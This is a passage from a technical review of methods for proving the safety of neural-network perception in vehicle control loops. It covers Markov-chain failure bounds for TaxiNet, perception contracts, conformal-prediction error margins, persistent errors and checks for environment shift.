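When segments can come in any order, including left turns makes the bound nearly useless. The smallest $\varepsilon$ that Watson and colleagues found for all three segment types was 0.74, which gives a failure chance of up to 93% after two segments. Without left turns, the smallest $\varepsilon$ was 0.13, which gives up to 43% after four segments. That is still far above the 6.9% for four right turns, so the rule is very loose here even without left turns. It is best kept for sequences that engineers cannot list in advance, with the exact calculation used for the rest.

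For straights alone, the rule gives a zero chance of failure over any number of segments, but only because errors that never occurred in the data are assigned a probability of zero. The researchers tested the network on 1,000 simulated readings for each state and segment type, and an error that never appears in 1,000 readings could still have a rate of up to 0.3% at 95% confidence. If those errors were assigned probabilities above zero, the chance of failure would also be above zero and would grow with the length of the track.

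### From estimates to a guarantee

The same problem affects every figure that Watson and colleagues compute. They treat measured fractions as true probabilities, so their results correspond to the inner number of the nested guarantee, $\beta$, with no confidence level. They write that the computed probabilities "should be taken with a grain of salt", but they say this because their models are highly simplified, not because the data are limited.

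To make the method a statistical guarantee, engineers would put an interval around each fraction in each condition's table. The total $\alpha$ would have to cover all the tables together, which for TaxiNet means 30 rows instead of 15. This change would probably affect the low bright-light figures most. The published part of the bright table has 262 images of an aircraft on the centreline pointing right. If those are nearly all the images of that state, a mistake that never occurred in them could still have a rate of up to 1.1%, more than the 0.9% failure chance computed for an entire 40-step run.

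Using intervals for the probabilities also makes scenarios harder to join. Let $v$ contain the failure chance from each state over the rest of the run. With fixed probabilities, adding a scenario in front changes $v$ to $b + Av$, with the same $A$ and $b$ whatever comes later. In an interval Markov model, the worst probabilities within a scenario depend on $v$, because $v$ determines which final states are dangerous. No single pair of $A$ and $b$ is therefore the worst for every continuation. Engineers can still get a valid bound by working backwards from the last scenario and choosing the worst probabilities at each step, but they have to repeat the calculation for each sequence. This would be quick for a model with fifteen states.

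The any-order rule allows scenarios in any order but fixes their length. If a cloud covers the sun after seven steps, the run is not a sequence of 20-step scenarios, so the bound doesn't apply to it. Engineers could define single-step scenarios so that the light can change at any step. But a 200-step run would then count as 200 scenarios, and any slack in $\varepsilon$ would accumulate over all of them.

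Scenarios can also be joined only if they share a set of states and the state includes everything that carries over from one scenario to the next. Watson and colleagues meet these requirements for the race car by rotating the coordinates at each corner. A network that averages its last few images would be harder to accommodate, because just after the light changed, its estimates would still depend partly on images from before the change, and neither table describes estimates based on such a mixture.

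Assuming that the race car always identifies its segment correctly may leave out some serious failures, since a car that mistakes a left turn for a straight would drive into the wall. The method could include such mistakes because its tables can hold any kind of estimate. Engineers could have the network report the segment type along with the position, then count how often it gets the type wrong. TaxiNet avoids the problem because its controller behaves the same way in all lighting.

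Instead of building a Markov chain, other researchers simulate the vehicle many times in each short scenario and combine the results statistically. Watson and colleagues note that simulation needs less computation but can't give their guarantee for arbitrary orders, because each simulated run has to use a particular order. Earlier simulation work could handle only memoryless requirements, such as staying on the road, where a safe past has no effect on what counts as safe now. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (2026) extends the approach to requirements that depend on earlier events, such as a car having to stop at a sign before it enters a junction.

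In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) combine tests with other kinds of evidence. They use manufacturers' guarantees for the sensors where these exist and concentrate testing on the conditions that remain uncertain. They report that this gives stronger probabilistic guarantees than testing the whole system at once with the same amount of computing.

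## Limiting the size of errors and proving safety within the limit

A perception contract limits the size of the network's errors, whereas the calculations so far used how often the network makes each mistake. Engineers have to find a limit that keeps the vehicle safe and then show that the network meets it.

### Finding the limit

The usual proof needs an *invariant set*, a set of safe states that the vehicle cannot leave in a single step. A vehicle that starts inside the set therefore stays there however long it runs.

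Take a car that is $y$ metres to the right of the middle of its lane and must stay within 2 m of it. At each step the controller corrects a fifth of the estimated offset, while wind or a sloping road can push the car up to 0.1 m either way. If the estimate is wrong by $e$, the next offset is

$$y' = y - 0.2\,(y+e) + w = 0.8y - 0.2e + w, \qquad |w|\le 0.1$$

If the car is inside the lane, its new offset is at most $1.6 + 0.2|e| + 0.1$ in size, which is at most 2 when $|e| \le 1.5$. The car therefore stays in its lane if no estimate is off by more than 1.5 m. The proof uses no probabilities and holds for errors in any order.

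The limit depends on the controller. If it corrected only a tenth of the offset, the pushes would accumulate and the limit would fall to 1 m. If it overshot by correcting one and a half times the offset, the limit would be 0.6 m.

The 1.5 m figure applies at the edge of the lane, and the car can tolerate much larger errors elsewhere. In a single step, it could tolerate an error of 5.5 m when it is 1 m from the middle and 9.5 m when it is exactly in the middle. The direction of the error also matters. At the right-hand edge, an estimate 3 m too far right only makes the car turn back more sharply.

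The same reasoning works for any linear system $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$ with a controller $u_t = K(x_t + e_t)$ that acts on the state plus an error. Repeating the step $t$ times gives

$$x_t = (A+BK)^t x_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{t-1}(A+BK)^i BK\, e_{t-1-i}$$

If no error is larger than $\varepsilon$, the sum is at most $\varepsilon\sum_i \lVert (A+BK)^i BK\rVert$. This bound stays finite however long the run lasts, provided the controller would stabilise the vehicle with perfect estimates. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *Refining Perception Contracts* that Dean and others have designed perception-based controllers for linear systems and analysed how well these controllers withstand simple perception errors.

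TaxiNet's loop is also linear for small angles. If the steering updates continuously, the worst sequence of errors moves the aircraft about 1 m off the centreline for each metre of position error, plus 0.6 m for each degree of heading error. An aircraft that starts on the centreline and aligned with it therefore stays within 8 m of it if the errors never exceed 4 m and 6 degrees. Boeing's stricter limit of 1.5 m would require error limits of about 0.8 m and 1 degree. Because the steering law damps swings well, a constant error moves the aircraft almost as far off the centreline as the worst varying error.

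Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, automated the search for a limit. They divide the states into regions and fit a linear function in each, which predicts the network's typical estimate from the true values. This makes a steady bias part of the model. An optimisation program then looks for the dangerous estimate that is closest to the typical one:

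$$r^* = \min_{x,z}\ \lVert z - (A_i\,m^*(x) + b_i)\rVert \quad \text{such that } f(x,g(z)) \notin I$$

Here $m^*(x)$ is the correct estimate for state $x$, $g$ is the controller, $f$ is the dynamics and $I$ is the invariant set. Any estimate that differs from the typical one by less than $r^*$ is safe everywhere in that region.

Hsieh and colleagues tried this on a simulated electric vehicle that uses LaneNet, a lane-detection network, to stay in a lane 4 m wide. With small regions, a narrow range of surroundings and a suitable invariant, over 90% of the network's estimates could fall within the safe radius. The share was much lower in some parts of the state space, which they attribute to a strict invariant that never lets the tracking error grow. In the lane example without wind, for instance, requiring that $|y|$ never grow would allow errors no larger than $|y|$, and so none in the middle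 of the lane.

Hsieh and colleagues also warn against treating the 90% as the probability that the vehicle is safe. They sampled test images evenly from the whole region, but the vehicle may spend most of its time in a small part of it.

### Contracts for landing and drone racing

Li and colleagues define a perception contract formally, as a map $M$ that gives a set of estimates $M(x)$ for each true state $x$ and meets two conditions:

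- *Conformance:* the network's estimate lies in $M(x)$ for every relevant state and environment.
- *Correctness:* the closed loop stays safe whichever estimates from these sets the controller receives.

A very large set easily satisfies the first condition but usually fails the second. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a similar definition and also applies contracts in reverse to find which states could have produced a given estimate.

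Hsieh and others (2022) and Astorga and others (2023) established the method for lane keeping. Li and colleagues later applied it to a simulated camera-guided aircraft landing. The aircraft starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point and 120 m above the ground, and must stay within successively smaller boxes as it approaches the runway. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation uses these points to estimate the aircraft's position and heading.

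Their algorithm fits a typical estimate and an error radius that both vary with the aircraft's state. It then computes every path the aircraft could take with errors within that radius. If some paths leave the boxes, the algorithm splits the set of starting states, removes the lighting conditions with the largest errors, and fits the contract again. It found a contract that passed after 12 rounds.

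The conditions that were not rejected form an irregular shape. When ambient light was near normal and the sun was 14 to 23 degrees off the runway direction, glare hid the runway points and the network performed poorly. It performed well in dimmer ambient light with the sun in the same place. The aircraft violated the requirement in 8 of 10 simulations under the rejected conditions.

The statistical part of this guarantee is much weaker than the proof. Li and colleagues asked for 90% conformance, with a tolerance of 1 percentage point and 99.9% confidence. Hoeffding's bound requires about 34,500 samples for this. They used 40,000, of which 92.4% met the contract. Strictly, the bound applies only to a contract chosen before the samples are drawn, but they fitted theirs to the same samples. The proof covers a run only if every estimate meets the contract. In 30 test landings, the network met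 it 98.6% of the time, with about 14 breaches per landing.

All 30 landings were safe, though one strayed outside the computed paths. From those 30 runs alone, one could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 90% of landings under these conditions are safe. For a drone that flies through gates, the contract guaranteed only 70% conformance. All 20 test flights under the accepted conditions were safe, but 19 of the 20 under other conditions were unsafe.

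### The weakest assumption for TaxiNet

To derive a requirement for TaxiNet's estimates, Păsăreanu and colleagues first check that the aircraft stays safe with perfect perception. Then they let the model's perception give any estimate at any time, mark every failure, and work backwards to find the estimates that make failure unavoidable. The requirement rules out these estimates and allows every other sequence. It is called the *weakest assumption*, and the modelled aircraft is guaranteed to stay safe if and only if the network satisfies it.

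In their smallest model, with three positions and three headings, the network has nine possible estimates, and each of the three steering commands follows from three of them. The analysis gives a requirement for each true state:

| True state | Safe steering commands | Safe estimates out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | Any | 9 |
| Centre, pointing to one side | Straight, or back towards straight | 6 |
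| Off to one side, straight | Straight, or towards the centre | 6 |
| Off to one side, pointing further out | Towards the centre | 3 |

Training a network to meet these requirements would be less restrictive than training it to estimate the exact state, because many wrong estimates would be acceptable. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that Boeing is using the specifications to help define requirements for the network.

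They also generate an assumption that refers only to the estimates, since an aircraft's true state isn't known during operation. This assumption has seven states in the smallest model and 301 in a model with 303 possible estimates, where it took 82 seconds to compute. These sizes match the number of positions and headings the aircraft can safely reach, because each command has exactly one outcome in the model. The aircraft's location can therefore be calculated from a known starting point and the list of commands. A real aircraft drifts, so a location calculated this way would gradually become wrong.

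TaxiNet does not satisfy the assumption. In the five-position model from earlier, an aircraft on the centreline pointing right gets a second right turn 9.5% of the time, which violates the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated that the chance of the network violating the assumption at some point in a run approaches 1 as the run gets longer. This is true both for TaxiNet and for a version with different accuracy, though the chance approaches 1 more slowly for the more accurate version.

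### Conformal prediction

Engineers can use conformal prediction to show that the network meets the limit. This method gives an error margin with a known chance of covering the network's error on the next case.

Suppose the network's errors on $n$ held-out cases are $R_1,\dots,R_n$, and a new case will have error $R_{n+1}$. The method assumes that the cases are *exchangeable*, so that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition. The new error is then equally likely to be the smallest of the $n+1$, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. The chance that it is no larger than the $k$-th smallest held-out error, $R_{(k)}$, is therefore at least $k/(n+1)$. To cover the new case with probability $1-\beta$, engineers choose

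$$q = R_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\beta)\rceil$$

This requires no knowledge of how the errors are distributed, but $k$ must be no larger than $n$, which means $n \ge 1/\beta - 1$. A 5% miss rate therefore requires at least 19 cases, and with exactly 19 the margin is the largest error among them.

A margin for single images isn't enough for a run, because 100 steps with a 5% miss rate each would almost certainly contain a miss. Engineers can use the union bound to split the 5% among the steps, which leaves 0.05% for each and requires 1,999 cases per step. The alternative is to treat a whole run as one case and score it by its largest error:

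$$S^{(j)} = \max_{k}\ \lVert x^{(j)}_k - \hat{x}^{(j)}_k\rVert$$

If each calibration run is scored by its largest error, nineteen runs are enough to set a margin that covers every step of a new run with probability 95%. *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) uses this score. The errors within a run can be related in any way, so the guarantee holds even when a shadow lasts the whole run, as long as such runs are as common in the calibration data as in operation.

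The 95% is an average over the choice of calibration runs as well as the new run. A particular set of 19 may contain only easy runs, which makes the margin too small. The chance that the margin from 19 runs covers less than 90% of future runs is 13.5%. To be 99% confident that the margin covers at least 95% of future runs, engineers need 90 calibration runs instead of 19.

The margin also applies only at the moments when the system takes an estimate. Jahanshahi and Chen extend it to the time in between using a bound on how fast the error can grow. If the error is at most $r$ at one estimate and grows no faster than $L$ times its size plus $\bar{w}$, then after a time $\tau$ it is at most

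$$r e^{L\tau} + \frac{\bar{w}}{L}\left(e^{L\tau}-1\right)$$

With $r = 0.5$ m, $L = 1$ per second and $\bar{w} = 1$ m/s, a gap of 0.1 seconds between estimates raises the margin to 0.66 m. More frequent estimates reduce this increase, but the engineers then have to recalibrate the margin. They use the margin to tighten the safety requirement, for instance by enlarging each obstacle in the controller's map.

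### Margins that depend on the state

A 95% guarantee over all cases can hide a high miss rate in some states. If 90% of images show the aircraft near the centreline, with a 1% miss rate, and 10% show it near the edge, with a 41% miss rate, the overall miss rate is 5%. In the lane example, the tolerable error was smallest near the edge, so the misses would be concentrated where they are most dangerous.

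*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (Suganda and Hu, 2026) addresses this for a robot that follows another by camera and must keep it in view. The follower's errors are small when the leader is near the centre of the picture and much larger and more variable when it is near the edges. A single margin is therefore too cautious near the centre and may be too small near the edges.

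One method groups the moments of each calibration run by how close the leader appears to be to the edge, and scores each run by its largest error within each group. Each group gets its own margin. The groups are based on the *estimated* state in both calibration and operation, because the follower has no access to the true state.

In simulation, robots with these margins held formation more successfully and tracked their leader more accurately than robots with a single margin. The method needs more data because each group requires 19 runs that enter it. If the margins for three groups must all hold at once with 95% probability, splitting the allowed 5% failure probability equally among them raises this to 59 runs per group. Enough runs may be hard to collect for the group near the edge, because a good controller rarely operates there. The guarantee is still an average within each group, so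 a margin can fail more often at a particularly difficult angle.

### When the margin changes the driving

A margin is meant to make the vehicle drive more cautiously, but that change in driving can invalidate the data used to set the margin. Suppose a robot passes close to chairs during calibration and its detector is never wrong by more than 10 cm. With a 10 cm margin, the robot keeps farther from the chairs and takes a route along the wall, where it sees them from unfamiliar angles. From those angles, the detector's errors may exceed 10 cm. This is another case of closed-loop shift, caused here by the margin.

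Jahanshahi and Chen assume that the calibration runs and the future run come from the same closed loop, and Suganda and Hu assume that they share the same controller, sensors, type of surroundings and distribution of starting states. But engineers must collect calibration runs before they know the margin, so the controller that uses the margin generally differs from the one that produced the data. Repeating the calibration with the new controller gives a new margin, which changes the driving again.

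Engineers can avoid this circularity by setting the margin first, then driving with it in place and counting the new runs in which an error exceeds it. If 90 independent runs contain none, they can claim with 99% confidence that errors stay within the margin in at least 95% of such runs. If the test fails, they need a wider margin and a fresh set of runs, and they have to divide the 1% chance of a false claim among all the tests they might make. They also have to start over if they later change the controller.

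### Calibrating over whole rooms

Mei, Dixit and colleagues avoid the problem by making the margin independent of the route. Their *Perceive With Confidence* (2025) extends the 2024 study by Dixit and colleagues of a robot in rooms full of chairs. They treat each room as one case, and its score is the smallest enlargement that makes the detected obstacles cover the real ones from *every* position in a fixed set:

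$$U_i = \min\{\,q : X_i^{\text{occ}} \subseteq X_{s,i}^{\text{occ}}(q)\ \text{for all } s \in S\,\}$$

Here $X_i^{\text{occ}}$ is the space obstacles occupy in room $i$, and $X_{s,i}^{\text{occ}}(q)$ is the space the robot marks as occupied when it looks from position $s$ and enlarges its detections by $q$. Since the score already includes the worst position, it doesn't matter which of these positions the planner visits, and engineers can replace the planner or change its settings without calibrating again.

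The researchers use about 400 calibration rooms and want 99% confidence, over the choice of those rooms, that the margin will cover 95% of new rooms. To get this, they have to choose a margin that at most 10 of the 400 rooms exceed, rather than the 20 that make up the worst 5%.

Because the guarantee covers all positions at once, the robot can also shrink the obstacles on its map as it moves and collects more views. Each enlarged detection contains the whole visible obstacle, so the true obstacle must lie in the overlap of the detections from different positions. A guarantee for single images would not justify shrinking them this way, because one bad detection among many could remove part of a real obstacle from the map.

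In simulation, calibration reduced missed obstacles by 70% compared with the unmodified detector, and the robot never collided. A second version replaces boxes around objects with a detailed map of occupied space. It raised the share of runs that reached their goal by 46% in cluttered rooms, also without collisions. On a real four-legged robot, the method improved safety by 40% over the alternatives and reduced missed obstacles by 93.3%. At higher speed, the safety improvement grew to 46.7%.

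The guarantee permits some collisions, so a perfect record in simulation suggests that the margins are wider than necessary. Overly wide margins are likely when a single awkward position, which the robot might never visit, can determine a room's score. The guarantee holds only if the obstacles stand still. The planner must be safe when the map is right, keep to the sampled positions, and handle hidden areas itself, because calibration covers only visible objects. The calibration rooms must also resemble the new ones, so the method gives no protection against environment shift.

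### Proofs through an image generator

Engineers can also prove a limit on the error for every image a generator can produce, instead of relying on a sample of images. In the generators that Katz et al. and others trained, part of the input was random noise with no physical meaning, so nobody could tell which real conditions a proof covered.

Akinwande and colleagues give their generator physical inputs, such as the lighting, each with a stated range. The proof covers all combinations of these conditions. It covers both lasting conditions and sudden changes, because it lets the conditions change at every step. Their generators also produce better images. Their largest taxiing model has less than a tenth as many parameters as the older one, but scores 0.904 against its 0.855 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical.

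For emergency braking, they divided the starting states, with distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, into 10,000 cells. In the greyscale version, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. Perception probably causes few of these failures, because by the benchmark's braking figures, the car couldn't stop in time from about 32% of the starting states even if it braked fully right away.

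The greyscale braking proof is complete, but its older image generator scores only 0.449 for similarity, compared with 0.823 for the new generator used in the colour version. The colour version leaves 1,825 cells undecided. To make it easier to verify, the researchers also replaced the benchmark's perception network with a simpler one whose distance errors are more than twice as large.

Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generators on simulated images, and write that no formal guarantee relates a generator to the camera it replaces.

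Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, narrow this gap with a generator that calculates what the camera should see instead of learning it from data. The calculation uses the camera's focal length and resolution and the known shape of a flat object, such as a traffic sign or runway marking. They also prove a limit on the error of the network that estimates the camera's position. The errors stayed within this limit on images of a traffic sign from a real event camera, which records changes in brightness.

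Santa Cruz and colleagues' proof holds only if the whole object is in view, different positions produce distinguishable images, and the black-and-white image differs from the calculated one by no more than a set number of pixels. On a taxiway, worn paint or a shadow across the centreline could push the difference past that limit. Engineers can measure the difference, but they still have to show how often real images stay within the limit.

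A learned generator needs a similar argument. Engineers could photograph a real runway from known positions and compare the network's estimates on the photographs with the range it gives on generated images from the same positions. They could then use conformal prediction to calculate a margin for the difference and add it to the proven error bound. The final guarantee would again be statistical and would hold only for surroundings like those in the photographs.

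### Contracts compared with counting

A contract doesn't quantify what happens after a breach, so its bound on the chance of failure must count every run with a breach as unsafe. The landing system has about 14 breaches in a typical run, so the contract gives no useful bound for it, even though every test landing under the accepted conditions was safe.

Counting would still give a figure for a network this unreliable, as it did for TaxiNet, but only if we assume that errors are independent from one step to the next. Calibrating a contract on whole runs avoids that assumption.

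Engineers can make a contract less brittle by allowing larger errors where the vehicle has room to spare. In the lane example, a car 1 m from the middle can recover from one error of 5.5 m if every later estimate is off by at most 1.5 m. That run would breach a fixed limit of 1.5 m, but engineers could prove it safe using a limit that varies with the car's position.

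## Checking that the test data still describe operation

Two of the assumptions behind these bounds are especially likely to fail in service. One is that the network's errors at successive steps are independent, given the vehicle's true state. The other is that the surroundings in operation resemble those in the test data. Păsăreanu and colleagues, who assume a fixed distribution of images for TaxiNet, call relaxing such assumptions "a challenging but important task for future research".

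### Errors that persist

Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 10% of frames, and the car crashes if it misses five frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing five given frames is $0.1^5$, or 0.00001. If every miss comes from one cause, such as glare that is present in all five frames or in none, the chance is 0.1, which is ten thousand times as high, even though the confusion matrix is the same.

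Most real causes last for a while and then stop. Suppose the detector misses the obstacle in every frame with glare and in no others, and glare affects 10% of frames. If glare in one frame continues into the next with probability $r$, the chance of missing five given frames is $0.1\,r^4$. The last column below gives the chance of five misses in a row at some point in a run of 100 frames:

| Average spell of glare | Five given frames all missed | Five in a row somewhere in 100 frames |
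|---|---|---|
| No persistence | 0.001% | 0.09% |
| 2 frames | 0.6% | 27% |
| 10 frames | 6.6% | 53% |
| 100 frames | 9.6% | 18% |
| Whole run | 10% | 10% |

Glare in spells of about ten frames is therefore worse than glare that lasts the whole run, because spells that short can still cause a crash and can occur in many different runs.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) calculates the chance of a dangerous sequence of errors from single-frame error rates, using a separate formula for each condition. In its example, a car waiting to turn left may misjudge an oncoming car's speed and pull out if it misplaces that car in several frames. The paper treats errors caused by rain as independent between frames, given that it is raining, but not errors caused by the oncoming car's reflective paint, because the paint is there in every frame.

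*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports simulations of a car following another vehicle. The share of runs without a collision rose with the share of frames in which the car detected the vehicle ahead, up to about 75%, then levelled off. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short enough.

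### Testing for persistence and modelling it

Engineers can check whether errors persist from one frame to the next by using logged runs for which they know the true positions. For every frame that follows an error, they look up the table's error rate for that frame's state, then add up these rates. If errors are independent given the state, the total should be close to the number of errors that occurred in those frames. With 400 such frames and an error rate of 10% in every state, they would expect 40 errors, and chance alone would rarely produce more than about 52. A count of 120 would mean that errors are three times as likely in frames that follow an error as the table implies.

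They should also measure the error rate for frames that follow a correct estimate. If the rate is 30% after an error and 8% after a correct estimate, the overall rate is about 10%, which matches the table, but the errors cluster. If the rate is 30% in both groups, the table is out of date.

This comparison works even on runs where the network steers the vehicle, because it uses the state the vehicle actually reached. Another common test, which randomly shuffles errors among frames with the same state, can mislead on such runs because an error also affects the next state.

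Repeating the comparison for frames 10 or 50 steps after an error helps distinguish a passing flash from a lasting shadow, since the two look alike from one frame to the next. Errors may also cluster because the states are coarse. For example, an aircraft may be harder to locate at the outer edge of the "far right" zone and stay there for many frames. The test can't distinguish this from glare, but both violate the independence that the Markov chain assumes.

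Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a small sample can miss rare conditions. If glare affects one run in a hundred, there is a 61% chance that none of 50 logged runs will include it.

When the cause is known, engineers can add it to the model's state. If $c$ is the current condition, such as clear or glare, and $Q(c,c')$ is the chance of switching from $c$ to $c'$, the transition probabilities become

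$$P\big((s,c),(s',c')\big) = Q(c,c')\sum_{y\,:\,f(s,\pi(y))=s'} p_c(y\mid s)$$

where $p_c$ is the table measured under condition $c$. For TaxiNet, two conditions would double the fifteen states to thirty, which a model checker can handle easily. The switching probabilities need intervals too. Suppose the logs contain 200 frames of glare and 20 occasions on which it ended. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the chance of ending at each frame is then about 6% to 15%, which puts the average spell anywhere between 7 and 16 frames. This assumes that glare is equally likely to end at every frame, which would be a poor description of a shadow that disappears when the aircraft turns.

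If nobody can label the condition or estimate how it switches, the model checker can use the worst condition at every step. The bound is then valid for any pattern of switching among the listed conditions, but it may be very pessimistic. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a related approach for the controller, in which the vehicle continually estimates both its state and the current condition, and plans using both estimates.

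Engineers can also avoid modelling the cause. They could prove that the car stops in time if it never misses the obstacle for more than four frames in a row, then count the test runs with a longer gap. Like other whole-run tests, this allows for any pattern of errors within a run but needs many runs when failures are rare.

### Comparing a new environment with the old intervals

An environment shift can change the camera images, how the vehicle moves, or both. Fog changes mainly the images, but ice also changes the steering. *KAGE-Bench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents that act on images, proves that if a controller reacts only to the current image, a purely visual change affects its behaviour only by changing the probability of each action in each state. Engineers can therefore deal with fog by checking the perception table, but for ice they must also check the equations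 of motion.

Peper and colleagues offer a way to check the table. They build an interval model from data collected in one environment, collect new data in another, and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals.

They do this with Bayesian statistics, which describes uncertainty about an unknown rate by a probability distribution over its possible values. An ordinary significance test would only reject or fail to reject the old model, and they want a graded answer. For each state, they start from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1, with all its parameters set to 1. This treats every possible row of the table as equally likely. If the new data contain $n_1,\dots,n_K$ cases of the $K$ possible estimates, the updated distribution, called the *posterior*, is

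$$\text{Dirichlet}(1+n_1,\ \dots,\ 1+n_K)$$

The *conformance* of state $s$ is the posterior probability that the whole row fits inside the old intervals:

$$1-\gamma_s=\Pr\big(L_{s,y}\le p_y\le U_{s,y}\ \text{for every estimate } y\ \big|\ \text{new data}\big)$$

They estimate it by drawing many random rows from the posterior and counting how many fit.

The starting distribution matters when data are scarce. In one example, a state has 11 possible estimates and 28 new observations. The starting distribution acts like one extra observation of each estimate, so it accounts for 11 of the 39 total observations, or 28%. An estimate that never occurred in the new data still gets an average probability of 1 in 39.

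TaxiNet's far-right images show how much new data the check needs. TaxiNet read none of the 629 images as left of the line, which put an upper limit of 0.48% on the rate of that error. If engineers collect 100 images in a new environment and see no such error, the posterior probability that the new rate is below 0.48% is only 38%. With 629 new images, the probability is 95% if there are no errors and 80% if there is one. These figures use two outcomes, "left of the line" and "anything else". By the time the probability is high enough to be reassuring, engineers have enough new images to bound the new error rate directly at the same 0.48%, so the check saves them little data.

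### The waypoint and mountain-car experiments

Peper and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated agent that must get within 2 units of a target in under 100 steps, without hitting barriers beyond it. The agent knows its own position exactly but receives a noisy estimate of the target's position, which becomes less noisy as the agent gets closer. The simulation has no camera or neural network. The researchers divided the area into 576 square tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. From the usual starting point, the resulting model guaranteed a 69% chance of success at $\alpha = 0.05$.

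To create a shift, they added a constant offset to the estimates, then collected 1,000 runs in each new environment. They summarised the conformance of all the states by its median:

| Offset | Successful runs | Median conformance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (four datasets) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0.00 |
| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0.00 |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0.00 |

Ten shifted environments all scored zero, so any threshold between 0 and 0.65 separates them perfectly from the unshifted ones. But the test was easy, because even the smallest of these offsets is larger than the target's radius and makes the agent fail half the time. The researchers left out offsets between 0 and 2.45 because they could not clearly label those environments as inside or outside the model, whose range for the success rate was 58% to 100%. Engineers would most need a check for these smaller offsets, since a vehicle that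 fails half its runs is easy to notice without one.

The experiments also show that choosing a smaller $\alpha$ widens the intervals, which makes it easier for a new environment to fit inside them but weakens the model's guarantee. Intervals from 0 to 1 would fit every environment and provide no guarantee. Tile size had an even larger effect on the guaranteed chance of success. Halving the tile width from 1 unit to 0.5 raised that chance from 3.6% to 99.98%, while conformance fell from 0.46 to 0.41.

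The second experiment does use images. Its task is mountain car, a standard test problem for learned controllers in which an underpowered car has to build up speed between two hills to reach the top of one. A vision network estimates the car's position from a picture with random noise added to its pixels. Under the model, the car has a guaranteed 99.91% chance of reaching the goal from the two starting states that the paper gives as examples. In both, the car is already close to the goal and moving at or near its top speed. By the benchmark's standard equations of motion, it would get there within four steps even if the controller pushed the wrong way every time, so these two results provide no evidence about perception.

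The new mountain car data came from 50 runs with the same noise level as the original data. The only evidence that the method detects a shift therefore comes from the waypoint agent, which has no camera.

### From single states to the whole table

The method's theorem has the same nested form as before. If the new system fits inside the interval model with probability at least $1-\gamma$, and the model guarantees safe runs with probability $1-\beta$, then the new system is safe with probability $1-\beta$, with confidence $1-\gamma$. "Fits" means that *every* row of the table lies inside its intervals at once. However, the algorithm calculates a separate value of $1-\gamma$ for each state, and Peper and colleagues recommend using the median as the overall value.

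The median can't be used for that. If TaxiNet's network became useless in seven of its fifteen states, the median would still come from one of the other eight. Those seven could be the states near the edge of the taxiway, where errors do the most harm.

Peper and colleagues present the theorem as a guarantee for their most conservative option, which uses the lowest value among the states. They prefer the median in practice because a state with little new data can drag the minimum down. But the minimum is also too high. The chance that all the states conform can't exceed the chance that the worst one does, and it is usually far lower. The method gives each state its own starting distribution and its own counts, so the posteriors are independent and the joint probability is the product:

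$$\Pr(\text{all states conform})=\prod_s (1-\gamma_s)$$

If all 576 tiles had 99% conformance, the minimum would be 99% and the product 0.3%. For a joint probability of 95%, each tile would need about 99.99% conformance. At the experiment's best median, 0.78, the product would be roughly $10^{-63}$.

The proof in the paper's appendix assumes that the whole model fits with probability $1-\gamma$, and never derives that number from the values for single states. The theorem is therefore sound if $1-\gamma$ is the joint probability, but neither the median nor the minimum of those values gives that probability. The theorem also expresses its confidence as a probability over fresh validation data, as with $\alpha$, but $\gamma$ is a degree of belief that depends on the data already collected and on the starting distribution.

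Replacing the median with the product would be correct but probably useless, because some rows may fail even if nothing has changed. The original intervals give 95% confidence for each row separately, so on average up to 29 of the 576 intervals could be wrong. With enough new data, the conformance of those rows would fall to zero, and so would the product.

A better option is to drop the requirement that every row fit. Engineers could draw complete tables from the posterior, use a model checker to calculate each table's chance of failure, and report how many meet the safety target. A changed error rate in a state that the vehicle rarely visits would then have little effect on the result. The waypoint model took about 15 seconds to check, so a thousand tables would take a little over four hours. The median is still useful as an alarm, the only use that the experiment tested.

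### Reweighting and worst-case bounds

When the mix of conditions changes but the network's behaviour under each condition does not, engineers can reweight the old test data. If a condition $z$ makes up a share $p(z)$ of the test images and $q(z)$ of operation, each image taken under that condition gets the weight $w = q(z)/p(z)$. The new error rate is the weighted average of the old results.

About 43% of Boeing's TaxiNet images are bright, and the network reads the heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. If 80% of the images in operation were dark, the reweighted accuracy would be 61% instead of 70%. For whole runs, engineers would instead compute the chance of failure in each kind of light and weight those chances by how often each kind occurs.

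Salay and colleagues use the same weighted sum for dangerous sequences of errors. They suggest taking the weights from sources outside the test programme, such as weather bureaus for rain and sunlight or sales statistics for car colours. The weights may vary by region and driving situation. Heavy rain, for instance, is more common on drives over slippery roads than on drives in general.

Reweighting rests on several assumptions. The weights have to be right, the error rates under each condition have to be the same as before, and the test data must include every condition that occurs in operation. No weight can make up for missing images of snow. Large weights also waste data, because $n$ weighted images are worth only about

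$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

unweighted ones. In the example above, the 11,108 images keep 82% of their value. If only 1% of them were dark, they would be worth about 170.

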